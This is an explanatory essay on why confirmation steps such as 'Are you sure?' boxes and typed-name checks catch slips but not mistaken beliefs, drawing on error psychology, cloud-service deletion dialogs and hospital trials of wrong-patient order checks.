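# Why confirmation friction catches slips but not mistaken judgments

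## What are slips, mistakes and forcing functions?

Confirmation friction is effort or delay that designers add between a request for an action and its execution, to catch human error before the action is carried out. The mildest kind is a dialog box with the question "Are you sure?" Stronger kinds make a person wait or type something before an irreversible step. How well friction works depends a good deal on the type of error, and psychologists have long sorted errors into types.

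Suppose a person clearing out a list of databases means to delete "sales-test" but clicks one row too high and deletes "sales". Now suppose she deletes "sales" on purpose because she thinks it is a spare copy, when it is the only one. The loss is the same in both cases, and a log of deletions would show the same line. But in the first case she clicked a row she didn't mean to click, while in the second she did what she meant to do because of a false belief.

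### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The wrong-row click is a slip because the person intends the right action but carries out a different one. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman defined slips this way in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), drawing on roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection. In one, a person threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. In another, a person put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup.

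In Norman's account, skilled people specify an action only at the top level. The intention activates a parent schema, an organised body of knowledge about how to do something, and the parent activates child schemas for the component parts. Each part runs when the situation matches its triggering conditions well enough. Because the match need not be exact, skilled action is quick but can go wrong. Norman's example is a drive to the fish store along a route that mostly coincides with the way home. If the schema for the turn-off is not active enough at the critical corner, the driver follows the familiar route and arrives home without fish. Norman calls this a capture error, because a well-practised habit takes over a less familiar sequence. People also make capture errors when they click through dialog boxes.

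Norman's 1983 paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, restates the definition of a slip for people using computer systems, as a case where the user intended the right thing but the result did not match. Both versions deliberately leave out a great deal. In 1981 Norman set aside errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, most of which are now called mistakes.

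A mistake is an error in which the person acts as intended, but the intention rests on a wrong belief, rule or plan. Norman (2013) points out in *The Design of Everyday Things* that carrying out the steps carefully doesn't help after that, because they belong to the wrong plan. The deletion of the supposed spare copy was a mistake in this sense.

The British psychologist James Reason, who developed the general classification with Norman, distinguishes the types with a short series of questions. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he first asks whether the person intended to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person did intend to act, he asks whether the actions went as planned. If they didn't, the error was a slip or a lapse. If they did but still missed the desired outcome, the plan was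 probably at fault. Reason's 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course quotes, counts a failure of execution as a slip or lapse whether or not the plan was good. One deletion can therefore involve both a mistaken plan and a slip, as when someone wrongly decides that "sales" is a spare, then misses its row and deletes "payroll".

A lapse is an error of memory, in which the person forgets an intended step. Reason groups lapses with slips, as failures to carry out a plan. Norman classifies lapses as slips or mistakes depending on what the person forgot. In his scheme, leaving the gas burner on after dinner is a slip, while a mechanic who loses track of a half-finished diagnosis has made a memory-lapse mistake, because the mechanic forgot part of the plan. The disagreement matters little for confirmation steps, because a confirmation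 box appears only when someone requests an action and can do little for a person who forgot to request it.

### Three levels of performance

Reason tied his types of error to the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer who distinguished levels of performance by how much thinking they involve. De Montfort University's *Types of Error*, a teaching handout, summarises Rasmussen's 1983 account. Skill-based behaviour consists of well-learned, automatic procedures. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a kind of situation and applies a stored rule for it. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule is at hand, so the person has to work out from general knowledge what is going on and what to do. One task usually mixes these levels. Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level and mistakes to the other two. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason took this mapping from Rasmussen's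 framework.

MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, a set of course notes on interface design, gives an example of a slip from the text editor vi, which has one command that saves a file and a slightly longer one that saves it and quits. A user who wants only to save may type the longer one out of habit. An example of a lapse, from Johnson's (2020) *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, is a person who fills in a long online form and closes the browser without submitting it. An administrator might make a rule-based mistake by deleting every folder that nobody has opened for a year, a rule that usually works, when one of those folders holds old tax records. Someone new to a file-syncing service might make a knowledge-based mistake by deleting files from a laptop to free up space, thinking the online copies will stay, when the service deletes those too.

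Reason and Norman define rule-based mistakes differently. When a family doctor fails to see that a feverish child has meningitis in the middle of a flu epidemic, Reason calls the mistake rule-based because the doctor misapplied a normally good rule. Norman calls a mistake rule-based only if the person diagnosed the situation properly and then chose the wrong response, so by his definition the doctor has made a knowledge-based mistake. Under either definition, the doctor believes something false and acts on it, and so would confidently confirm the prescription if asked.

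Mode errors are harder to label as slips or mistakes. A mode is a state of a device in which the same control has a different effect. Norman reports an experimental text editor in which trying to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, and then the means of undoing the damage. He classes this as a slip, but he also writes that the person's intention and its execution were in order and that the fault lay in how the person had classified the situation, which sounds very much like a wrong belief. The same difficulty arises when somebody runs a delete command on the live system, thinking it is the test system. Whether a confirmation step helps there probably depends less on the label than on whether the step shows which system is about to lose its data.

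MIT's rough figures put slips and lapses at perhaps 60 percent of all errors, because people spend most of their time following learned procedures. The share varies a lot with the setting. The chance of an error on any single step of a learned procedure is typically 1 to 5 percent, and it is much higher for a step that calls for a rule or for problem-solving. Norman notes that novices are more likely to make mistakes and experts more likely to slip, because experts do so much without paying attention to it. Designers who aim friction at slips are therefore targeting the more common type of error, and the one typical of the people who know the system best.

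### Forcing functions

A forcing function is a design constraint that prevents a person from proceeding until a condition is met. One of Norman's examples is a car that will not start without its key. Customers used to leave their cards in cash machines so often that many machines now hold back the money until the customer has taken the card. This guards against the lapse because people rarely forget the money they came for, and they have to take the card to get it.

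Norman describes three kinds:

- An interlock forces operations into the proper order. A microwave oven cuts its own power the instant someone opens the door, and an automatic car stays in Park until the driver presses the brake.
- A lock-in keeps an operation going and stops a person from ending it too early, as when a program with unsaved work refuses to quit until the user has said what should happen to it.
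- A lockout keeps people away from a dangerous place or prevents an event. In many American public buildings a gate on the ground-floor landing stops people who are fleeing a fire from running on down into the basement.

All three are a nuisance in ordinary use, and people get around them. A dead man's switch stops a machine when the operator lets go, but some operators tied the switch down or put a weight on it. Norman admires the stairwell gate because it obstructs people enough that they notice they are leaving the ground floor, but not so much that they prop it open.

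An "Are you sure?" box is also formally a forcing function, because the deletion waits until the user meets a condition. In the microwave, the condition is the safe state itself, since the cook's hands are outside when the door is shut. Clicking OK has no such connection to the danger. It is just as easy when the row is wrong or no second copy exists. A typed-name confirmation at least ties the condition to the object by requiring the user to type the name of the thing about to be deleted or changed.

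Timing also makes the confirmation box less effective. Norman remarks that it appears just after people have asked for the action, when they are usually certain they want it. MIT warns that if the box follows every deletion, expert users come to treat Delete and OK as a single procedure and stop reading the message in between. Norman gives a harmless example from his own work. He no longer saves a file before quitting, because he knows the program will ask and he can save it then.

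A confirmation box can still alert a person who never meant to ask for a deletion, and designers can make it harder to accept by accident. Johnson recommends making Cancel the default answer, so that confirming takes an extra keystroke. He praises a Samsung pocket camera on which deleting every photo takes five steps, including moving the selection from No to Yes. Those steps make an accidental yes unlikely, but an owner who wrongly believes that the photos are already on a computer will complete all five.

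### Agents, approvers and habitual approval

So far, one person has chosen the action and carried it out. Software now often chooses the action instead. An agent here is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or deleting files. The approver is the person asked to allow or refuse an action the agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes to delete "sales" and a request appears on the approver's screen.

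The approver makes a slip if she reaches for Refuse and hits Allow. She makes a mistake if she reads the request, wrongly concludes that "sales" is a spare copy, and allows it. A third possibility, which may be the most common, is habitual approval. This means approving a request by routine, without evaluating it. For example, she might allow the fortieth request of the afternoon without taking it in because it looks like the thirty-nine before it.

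This case doesn't fit neatly into the split between slips and mistakes. She fully intended to check but didn't. She pressed the button she meant to press, so the press wasn't a slip like the wrong-row click. She also may not have formed a wrong belief about the deletion. If somebody asked her afterwards what she had taken "sales" to be, she might truthfully say that she hadn't assumed anything about it.

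Writers on ordinary software classify the unread dialog box in different ways. Johnson calls confirming without thinking a capture slip, in which the habit of saying yes takes over. It could also be called a lapse, since the person omits the intended check. Reason's 1990 list of failures, as the University of New Mexico course presents it, puts both inattention and omissions at the skill-based level. Norman describes telling his computer to close a window without noticing that a different window was active, then dismissing the dialog box unread. He classifies the command as a memory-lapse slip and the decision not to read the box as a mistake. If an approver knowingly skips the reading because everybody on the team does, her conduct resembles what Norman calls a routine violation, a breach of procedure so frequent that people ignore it. He does not count deliberate violations among the errors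 he studies.

Which of these is right depends on whether she decided not to read, and by the fortieth request she may not know that herself. It seems better to treat habitual approval as a failure of checking, separate from any error about the action, because the two need different remedies. Better information in the request can correct a wrong belief if the person approving it reads it. Requiring extra effort can interrupt a routine, but it is likely to become part of the routine if every request requires it.

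### The hindsight objection

The main criticism of this vocabulary concerns the word "error". People apply it after something has gone wrong, once they know the outcome, and then tend to stop asking questions. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue that "human error" is not a well-defined category of performance, and that attributing an error to someone is a social and psychological process rather than an objective, technical one. They also hold that knowing the outcome biases judgments of how people acted, and that an erroneous action is a symptom that should start an investigation rather than end it. In the foreword's example, an operator must enter one number when a screen flashes A and another when it flashes B. One day he enters the wrong number and the machine blows up. Many people conclude it was operator error and nothing more needs explaining. Others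 blame the managers and designers, who protest that they could not have known the consequences, and someone in the crowd reminds everyone that they have the benefit of hindsight.

Reason shares part of this worry. He writes that managers, journalists and lawyers expect a terrible outcome to have an equally terrible cause, when the cause is often an ordinary slip. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. Psychologically, this was the same kind of slip as the trip to the fish store.

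The objection is strong in the case of approvers. When an agent deletes a live database with someone's permission, it is easy to blame it on "approver error" without asking what the request displayed or how many others came before it. Norman would drop the concept of error altogether and say instead that people need help putting their goals into a form the technology can use. Yet his book still distinguishes slips from mistakes throughout, because they call for different designs.

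The distinction is useful because slips and mistakes need different remedies. Some American police officers have shot people while, by their own account, intending to fire a Taser. They knew which weapon was which, so telling them again would not have helped. According to MIT's notes, police changed their policy to put the Taser on the side of the weaker hand, away from the gun. It is unclear from the notes whether the confusion was a capture error or a mix-up between similar objects, but the remedy makes sense either way. Against mistakes, Johnson's main advice is to give people accurate information that is easy to understand. For the database believed to be a spare copy, that might mean showing when someone last wrote to it and which programs still use it.

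A designer can ask in advance how a step could go wrong as a slip and how it could go wrong as a mistake, without having to judge anyone's state of mind after an accident. Johnson's example is the Reply All button. One person hits it while aiming for Reply, and another clicks it on purpose, not knowing that some of the recipients work for a different company. Moving the two buttons apart helps the first person, but the second needs to see, before sending, that some of the addresses are outside the company.

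## How does a typed-name confirmation work, and which errors can it stop?

If the program had required the administrator who clicked "sales" instead of "sales-test" to type the database's name, she would have had one more chance to catch her mistake before losing the database. Her likelihood of catching it would have depended mostly on where she got the name she typed.

### From the request to the deletion

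GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, requires this step before an owner can delete a repository, which is a project's files and their history. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the owner opens the repository's settings, scrolls down to the "Danger Zone" and clicks "Delete this repository". The owner then clicks two more buttons, labelled "I want to delete this repository" and "I have read and understand these effects", before typing the repository's name into a box and clicking the last button. GitHub says the typing is meant to verify that the owner is deleting the correct repository.

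Most typed-name dialogs work in much the same way. The person's first click selects the item to delete and opens a dialog whose final button is disabled. As the person types, the program compares the text with the item's name and enables the button only when the two are identical. Clicking the button then starts the deletion. A misspelled name leaves the button disabled, and nothing the person types can switch the deletion to a different item.

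The program compares the name a person typed with the name of the item she selected. It has no record of what she meant to delete. Suppose an administrator means to delete "sales-test" but clicks the row for "sales". If she types "sales-test" from memory, the names don't match, so the button stays grey and she has to find out why. If she reads "sales" in the dialog and types that, the names match, and one more click deletes the wrong database.

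The two names in this example also pose a problem because one is the start of the other. If the program checks after every keystroke, the button turns on when she finishes typing "sales" and turns off again when she types the hyphen. Someone watching the button while typing might well stop at "sales" and click.

Typing a name only helps if the name differs between the things a person is likely to confuse. Programmers often keep their own copy of somebody else's repository under a different account but with the same name. If both are called "website", typing that name won't distinguish the copy from the original, but typing the account name as well will. Similarly, if a company's live and test systems each have a database called "orders", an administrator who has confused the two systems will type "orders" correctly in either one, so the required text needs to include the name of the system.

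Cloud providers combine the typed name with other safeguards. AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket* explains how to delete a bucket, which is a container for files in Amazon's cloud storage. The owner must first empty the bucket, then select it, enter its name and click "Delete bucket". AWS cannot restore the bucket afterwards. Emptying is closer to the microwave's interlock than typing is, because it is directly connected to the danger. An owner who thought the bucket was empty may also find four thousand files in it, which typing the name would not have revealed.

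A Google Cloud project groups the resources that an application uses. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, the owner shuts down a project by entering its ID and clicking "Shut down anyway", and then has 30 days to restore it. But some services delete their data sooner. Cloud Storage, for example, may delete files after 7 days.

### Names on the command line

Many administrators delete things by typing commands, where the name often selects the target rather than confirming it. With one command, AWS customers can delete a bucket and every file in it, provided that the bucket doesn't keep old versions of its files. They enter the bucket's name only once, to select it, so there is no earlier selection to compare it with. If a typing slip produces another bucket's name, the command selects that bucket.

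Heroku, a service that runs other people's apps, asks users to confirm an app's name before destroying it. The Japanese tutorial *【Heroku】アプリを削除したい!(Heroku CLI)* (2022) reproduces the warning that appeared when a user tried to destroy an app called my-app. The user could either type my-app or run the command again with `--confirm my-app`. The typed name is a useful check because the rest of the command doesn't have to name the app, and the target can come from a setting on the computer. If someone forgets that the setting still points to the live app and confirms with the test app's name, they should get a mismatch instead of a deletion.

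GitHub's command-line tool has a similar safeguard. Users can add `--yes` to skip the confirmation prompt, but only if they also name the repository they want to delete. Without a name, the command applies to the repository they are working in, and GitHub's *gh-repo-delete* (2025) explains that the tool then ignores `--yes` and prompts them anyway. This guards against being in the wrong folder, but not against writing the wrong name.

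Other tools use a fixed option that doesn't include the name of the item being deleted. DigitalOcean's *doctl apps delete* (2026) lists `--force`, which deletes an app without a prompt. The tool from Bird, a messaging company, requires `--yes` to delete an app and never prompts. A user who always adds the option, or keeps it in a script, gets no protection from it.

### What each kind of confirmation can catch

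Confirmation steps differ in what the person has to supply, and that largely determines which slips they can catch.

| What the person supplies | Deletion requested by accident | Wrong item selected |
|---|---|---|
| A click on Yes or OK | Often caught, unless a second stray click or a habit follows | Caught only if the dialog names the item and the person reads it |
| A fixed word, such as DELETE | Nearly always caught | No better than a click |
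| The item's name, shown in the dialog | Nearly always caught | Caught if the person types the intended name, or notices the wrong one while copying |
| An identifier from memory, not shown | Nearly always caught | Usually caught, unless the person looks it up beside the wrong item |

A plain click can at least catch low-level slips. MIT's *User Interface Design & Implementation* gives the example of pressing the mouse button before the pointer has reached its target. If that press lands on Delete, a dialog gives the person a chance to back out. The wording matters more when the person meant to delete something. The command-line prompt in Oracle's *Deleting an Object Storage Bucket* reads "Are you sure you want to delete this resource?" and doesn't name the bucket, so a careful person has to look back at the command to check which one it is. Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions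 In User Interfaces* (2024) advises designers to put the action on the button itself, and where possible the name or amount too. A customer who meant to pay $9.70 might notice the mistake if the button reads "Pay $97" instead of "Confirm".

Typing DELETE guards against accidents much better than a plain click does, because brushing against the keyboard won't produce those six letters in order. But the word is the same for every item, so the administrator who clicked the wrong row can type it correctly and still lose "sales". She might notice the name elsewhere in the dialog, but she might also have noticed it there with a plain click.

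Requiring a person to type an identifier from memory comes closest to testing what she had in mind, because the dialog gives her nothing to copy. It's also the hardest method to use. A person who forgets the name will look it up, quite possibly in the same list where she clicked the wrong row. Some identifiers are impossible to remember. The example in DigitalOcean's help text is a hyphenated string of 32 letters and digits, which people would have to paste.

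None of these steps catches an administrator who mistakenly believes that "sales" is a spare copy, since she can type the name from memory without hesitating. Her intention matches the target, so a check that is better at comparing the two lets her pass more smoothly.

A dialog can still help someone with a mistaken belief if it provides information as well as the typed-name check. The tutorial *How to Delete a Google Cloud Project* describes a large warning, above the box for the project's ID, that covers any activity in the project over the past 30 days. Google Cloud also offers optional warnings for projects whose recent use suggests they are important. Someone who thinks a project is abandoned could learn from either warning that it isn't. The information would correct the belief, though having to type may keep the person on the page long enough to read it.

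### Copying and pasting

Copying the name from the dialog and pasting it defeats the check, because the program then compares the target's name with a copy of that name, and the two match whether or not the person selected the right item. Retyping the name from the dialog weakens the check for the same reason, but the person has to look at each part of the name, which pasting doesn't require, and so has some chance of noticing that "-test" is missing.

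Linux Handbook's tutorial says that users cannot paste the name into GitHub's box and have to type it. According to the tutorial, this gives them time to think, since people have to be mindful while typing. That seems only partly right, because their attention may go to the spelling. A person can check every hyphen in a long name and never consider whether anyone still needs the repository.

Even if a site blocks paste, a script can supply the name. NullDev (2023), in *GitHub Repo Delete Name Copy*, published a small browser script that fills in the repository's name automatically on GitHub's deletion page, so anyone who installs it can confirm with just a click again. The one-line program by akkijp, in *Delete all heroku apps from bash terminal*, runs the destroy command on every app in a user's Heroku list, passing each app's name as both the target and the confirmation. The check therefore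 always passes without the user having to check any of the names. That may be what someone closing an account wants, but the confirmation won't stop the program from deleting an app she meant to keep.

Pasting the name can catch a slip if the name comes from a source independent of the click that selected the item. Suppose a colleague has sent the administrator a written request to delete "sales-test", but she opens the dialog for "sales" by mistake. If she copies the name from the request and pastes it into the dialog, the match fails and she discovers the slip. The program's comparison is probably more reliable than checking by eye. Designers who block pasting to keep people from copying the name out of the dialog also keep them from copying it out of the request.

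### Why the effort wears off

Even people who start out reading every dialog tend to stop. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that a confirmation that always gets the same answer becomes part of the habit it was supposed to interrupt. MIT's lecture notes warn about the same problem, in which Delete and OK merge into a single action. A person who then clicks Delete on the wrong row clicks OK as usual, so the confirmation is weakest against slips made out of habit.

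Reading the dialog also rarely helps the user. A column that Microsoft (2018) published in its magazine for programmers describes users who click Yes three times a day and essentially never click No. That is 750 confirmations over a working year of 250 days. If one of them followed a slip, the user would have learned from the other 749 that the question can be ignored. The column concludes that a confirmation box never makes anyone stop and think, which is surely too strong. A person who triggers the box with a stray click during other work is not in a routine of deleting, and may well notice it for that reason.

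The largest experiment here concerns consent rather than deletion. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog, which differed in three features. They also looked at how long people took to respond and whether they opened the online help, as signs of whether they had thought about the answer. Polite requests and button texts that pointed to a voluntary decision made people less likely to consent, although politeness generally helps in social psychology. The more the dialog resembled a EULA, the licence agreement that users must accept before installing many programs, the more likely people were to accept it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that people had become used to dialogs that block the way until they agree.

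This supports Raskin on an important point. The habit apparently wasn't tied to one dialog, since people carried it over to a new one that looked similar. People may therefore answer a deletion dialog out of habit, even if they have never seen it before, if it looks like many others. But the experiment didn't follow individual users as a habit formed, and the researchers presumed the link to licence agreements. People may also be more careful when deleting a database, because that might have a consequence they can see at the time, whereas accepting terms doesn't.

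Cookie notices, the banners used to request permission to track website visitors, provide a further hint. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) tested such notices on 36,395 website visitors. Some notices had only an Accept button. On mobile devices, 50.8 percent of visitors clicked it when it was highlighted, compared with 39.2 percent when it was a plain text link. On desktop computers, the figures were 26.9 and 21.1 percent. The highlighting didn't change what visitors were accepting, so the extra clicks were a response to how the button looked.

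Raskin's argument about habit applies fully to typing the word DELETE, which is the same six letters every time. Names vary, so a person can't learn one sequence of keystrokes for all of them, but she can learn to find the name in the dialog and copy it into the box. That procedure works for every item, including the wrong one. A typed name probably resists habit longer than a click does, because it is slower and people encounter it less often, but copying it can still become a habit.

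Designers also can't rely on users to report that the protection has worn off. In both experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), participants reported more control when one of the options was obstructed. Someone who has just typed a repository's full name may likewise feel that she has checked it.

### When the friction is worth using

The Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, recommends requiring an unusual response, such as typing a word, only for actions that are rare and particularly dangerous, because even this response will become automatic if people have to give it too often. For routine actions it recommends no confirmation at all.

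Those two pieces of advice conflict for actions such as payments, which are usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. The consultancy suggests looking at what is unusual for the particular person. A bank could require confirmation only for payments at least twice as large as the customer's normal range. Someone who usually pays bills of $100 to $500 would have to confirm a payment of $1,100, but someone who routinely pays $10,000 bills would not. Customers would then see the dialog mostly when there is some reason to suspect an error.

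Microsoft's design guide suggests first looking for a way to avoid asking for confirmation. Designers can keep destructive commands physically apart from the others, as with Reply and Reply All. They can also let people undo the action. Windows usually doesn't need to confirm a file deletion because the user can get the file back from the Recycle Bin. Undo also works for mistakes, if the person discovers the false belief while undoing is still possible.

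By these standards, GitHub's use of typed names is reasonable, since most people seldom delete a repository and owners can restore only some deleted repositories, and only within 90 days. But an action that is rare for most users may be routine for some. A programmer who clears out sixty old repositories in an afternoon will type sixty names, and by the twentieth she has probably stopped checking them. She would be safer checking a single list of all sixty before deleting any.

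## How many slips does retyping catch?

The best measurements of retyping come from hospitals. Clinicians order drugs, scans and blood tests through a computer, and occasionally one enters an order in the wrong patient's record. This is much like clicking the wrong row in a list of databases, because the clinician meant the order for a different patient. Some hospitals have tried to prevent these errors by making clinicians type a few details about the patient before ordering anything.

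### Counting wrong-patient orders

Hospitals learned of very few of their wrong-patient orders through voluntary staff reports. These reports had suggested about nine per hospital per year, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which describes work by the physician Jason Adelman and his team. The team instead searched the ordering system's records for cases where a clinician placed an order for one patient, withdrew it within ten minutes, and placed it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. They named this measure retract-and-reorder.

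Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, investigated 223 cases of the sequence to see whether it indicates an error, and confirmed 170 of them (76.2 percent) as wrong-patient orders. They then used the measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders. About one clinician in six had done so at least once.

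The team also telephoned clinicians soon after the event to ask what had happened. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, report that interruptions accounted for 80.6 percent of the errors. Only 10.6 percent came from clicking the name next to the intended one, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe clinicians switching to another record to deal with an interruption and then placing the original order without switching back.

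This is much like a mode error, because the clinician is wrong about which record is open. But the error doesn't affect her treatment decision, and the order doesn't go to the patient she intends, so it still makes sense to call this a slip.

### The three-arm trial

Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups in a trial that ran from December 2010 to June 2011. The first group ordered as usual. The second saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to continue. The third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before reaching the order screen. The analysis covered 901,776 ordering sessions.

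According to Columbia University, the click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent, and re-entry reduced them by 41 percent. Because these events are so rare, their rate fell by practically the same percentages, so one can apply both figures to the 2009 baseline of 58.

| Check | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Wrong-patient orders left per 100,000 | Range implied by the interval |
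|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 58 | – |
| One click | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) | about 49 | 42 to 57 |
| Re-entry | 0.60 (0.50–0.71) | about 34 | 29 to 41 |

The click may have had almost no effect, since the top of its range is 57. Re-entry clearly had an effect, and its range lies just below the click's, which is good evidence that re-entry works better than clicking.

The true effects may be somewhat larger than these, because nearly a quarter of the events that the measure flags aren't wrong-patient orders. Spector and colleagues give the example of a clinician who cancels a duplicate order and then happens to place the same order for the next patient. An identity check shouldn't prevent events like that. If it prevents none of them, then for every 100 flagged events, the 40 that re-entry eliminates all come from the 76 that are real errors. Re-entry would then have prevented a little over half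 of the real errors, and the click about a fifth.

Re-entry must also have caught many mode errors, in which the clinician was in the wrong record without knowing it. Interruptions caused about 80 percent of wrong-patient orders, so catching every error with another cause would have reduced the total by only about 20 percent, less than the reduction observed. Having to enter a particular patient's details apparently makes some people notice whose record is on the screen.

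About 34 errors per 100,000 orders still remain, which would be around 3,100 a year at the four hospitals' 2009 volume. These errors likely persist partly because clinicians can copy the initials and age from the record in front of them, as people copy a repository's name from the dialog. The trial's results don't show how often this happened.

Re-entry also takes time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), which describes a later project at St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx, reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports 3,281,544 orders in the trial, or between three and four per session, so re-entry added a little under two seconds per order. For every 100,000 orders, clinicians would spend about 50 hours on re-entry and prevent about 24 errors,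 or roughly two hours per error prevented.

### Is it the typing or the pause?

The project at St. Barnabas used a similar check, in which clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth. If a clinician typed them wrongly, a second alert let her correct a typing error. If she got them wrong again, the system blocked the order. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that over eight weeks, retract-and-reorder events in the emergency department fell from an average of 6.125 a week to 4, or by 35 percent.

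That is close to the randomised trial's result, but it is much weaker evidence. The hospital compared one period with another, and the fall amounts to 17 fewer events in eight weeks. The emergency department's share of all such events in the health system also fell, from 37 to 19 percent. If both sets of figures are right, events in the rest of the system must have risen by more than half, so event counts evidently vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the check.

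Some staff told the project team that the prompt made them realise they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything. They then cancelled and chose the right one. The software never compared anything in those cases, so a prompt that only delayed them briefly might have worked as well.

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a confirmation dialog in five emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, it asked the clinician to confirm the patient's identity and stayed on the screen for at least 2.5 seconds, but it required no typing. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. The study wasn't randomised, but the reduction held up when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group.

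A click cut errors by 16 percent, an enforced pause by 30 percent and re-entry by 41 percent. The exact differences aren't reliable, because the pause figure comes from a different study in a different setting. But a large part of the benefit seems to come from making people stop and look at the name, with typing adding some more.

The pause also kept most of its effect. After two years the rate of wrong-patient orders was still 24.8 percent lower than before the dialog. Going by Raskin's argument about habit, the effect should have faded much more, since these clinicians saw the same dialog at every session and nearly always gave the same answer. The arrival of new staff may partly explain why it didn't, and other things may have changed in two years. Even so, this is the best evidence available on whether such a check wears off, and it suggests that the benefit can fade slowly. It may matter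 that nobody could dismiss the dialog in under 2.5 seconds, however practised they were. On average people looked at it for 4.2 seconds.

Green and colleagues calculate that the dialog took 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented. At 4.2 seconds each, that is nearly 1,300 dialogs. The dialog added an average of 2.1 minutes to a shift, so a physician would work about 43 shifts for each error prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the error would have done and how common it is, because a check that interrupts everybody takes more time per catch when slips are rarer.

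### Photographs and open records

Patient photographs avoid most of this extra effort. The hospital takes a picture at registration, and the record system shows it in a banner at the top of the screen. Clinicians don't have to click or type anything.

In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) studied about 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. Patients without a photograph had 186 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders, and patients with one had 133. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, the researchers found 43 percent lower odds of an event for patients with a photograph. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40 percent lower adjusted odds with a photograph across three children's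 hospitals.

At face value, a photograph reduces wrong-patient orders about as much as re-entry does. But the patients with photographs weren't chosen at random, and in Boston the sickest patients were less likely to have one. That probably made photographs look less effective than they were, because the sickest patients also had fewer wrong-patient orders. The patients with and without photographs could also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

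A later randomised trial makes the result more convincing. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how Adelman's team compared four arrangements: a photograph in the banner, a photograph in a pop-up that clinicians had to click through, both together, and no photograph. All three versions with a photograph significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner worked about as well as the pop-up, and adding the pop-up to the banner brought only a small, statistically insignificant improvement. Adelman concluded that the extra interruption was probably not worth it.

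This counts against the idea that effort stops slips. An extra click seems to add little if the screen already makes it obvious whose record is open. The trial didn't include typing, so retyping might still prevent some slips that a photograph doesn't.

Distinctive names can also help people avoid choosing the wrong record. Hospitals used to register newborns as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that when a neonatal intensive care unit added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, though this was again a before-and-after comparison. Administrators can similarly give the live and test versions of a database clearly different names and colours. US guidance tells hospitals to make the test version of a record system look clearly different from the live one.

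Limiting clinicians to one open record at a time was less successful. The limit seemed sensible because interruptions cause most wrong-patient orders, and US guidance recommended it in 2016 on the basis of expert opinion. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* reports no significant difference in wrong-patient orders between clinicians limited to one open record and those limited to four, in a randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians who placed more than 12 million orders.

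In practice, the limit on open records also created new dangers. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians got around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. The revised guidance drops the limit and strongly recommends photographs. Someone with only one record open can still have the wrong one open, and the limit does nothing to alert them. So friction can also fail to catch slips if it doesn't draw attention to the error.

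### The errors that nobody withdraws

Apart from the voluntary reports, all these results rest on retract-and-reorder, which counts only errors that clinicians notice and correct themselves. It misses a drug ordered for the wrong patient if the clinician never notices the error, if she notices it after half an hour, or if a pharmacist stops the order. The trials therefore measured a reduction in errors that clinicians would have caught anyway.

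Spector and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses errors that reach the patient. They defend it because near misses have the same causes and are up to 100 times more common, which gives researchers enough events to run a trial. This is reasonable for how errors start, since an interruption can put someone in the wrong record whether or not she later notices. But harm also depends on whether she notices, and Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, found very little data on how clinicians discover their own errors. A dialog may mostly alert people who would have noticed a minute later without it.

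According to the St. Barnabas paper, clinicians in Green's study backed out of about 1 in 200 sessions because they had the wrong patient. The study needed nearly 1,300 dialogs to prevent each event, so clinicians backed out about six times for every event that disappeared from the count. Some of them would presumably have noticed the wrong name before placing an order, so the dialog helped them very little. Others might never have noticed, and for them the dialog did more good than the measure shows. We can't tell from these figures how many there were of each.

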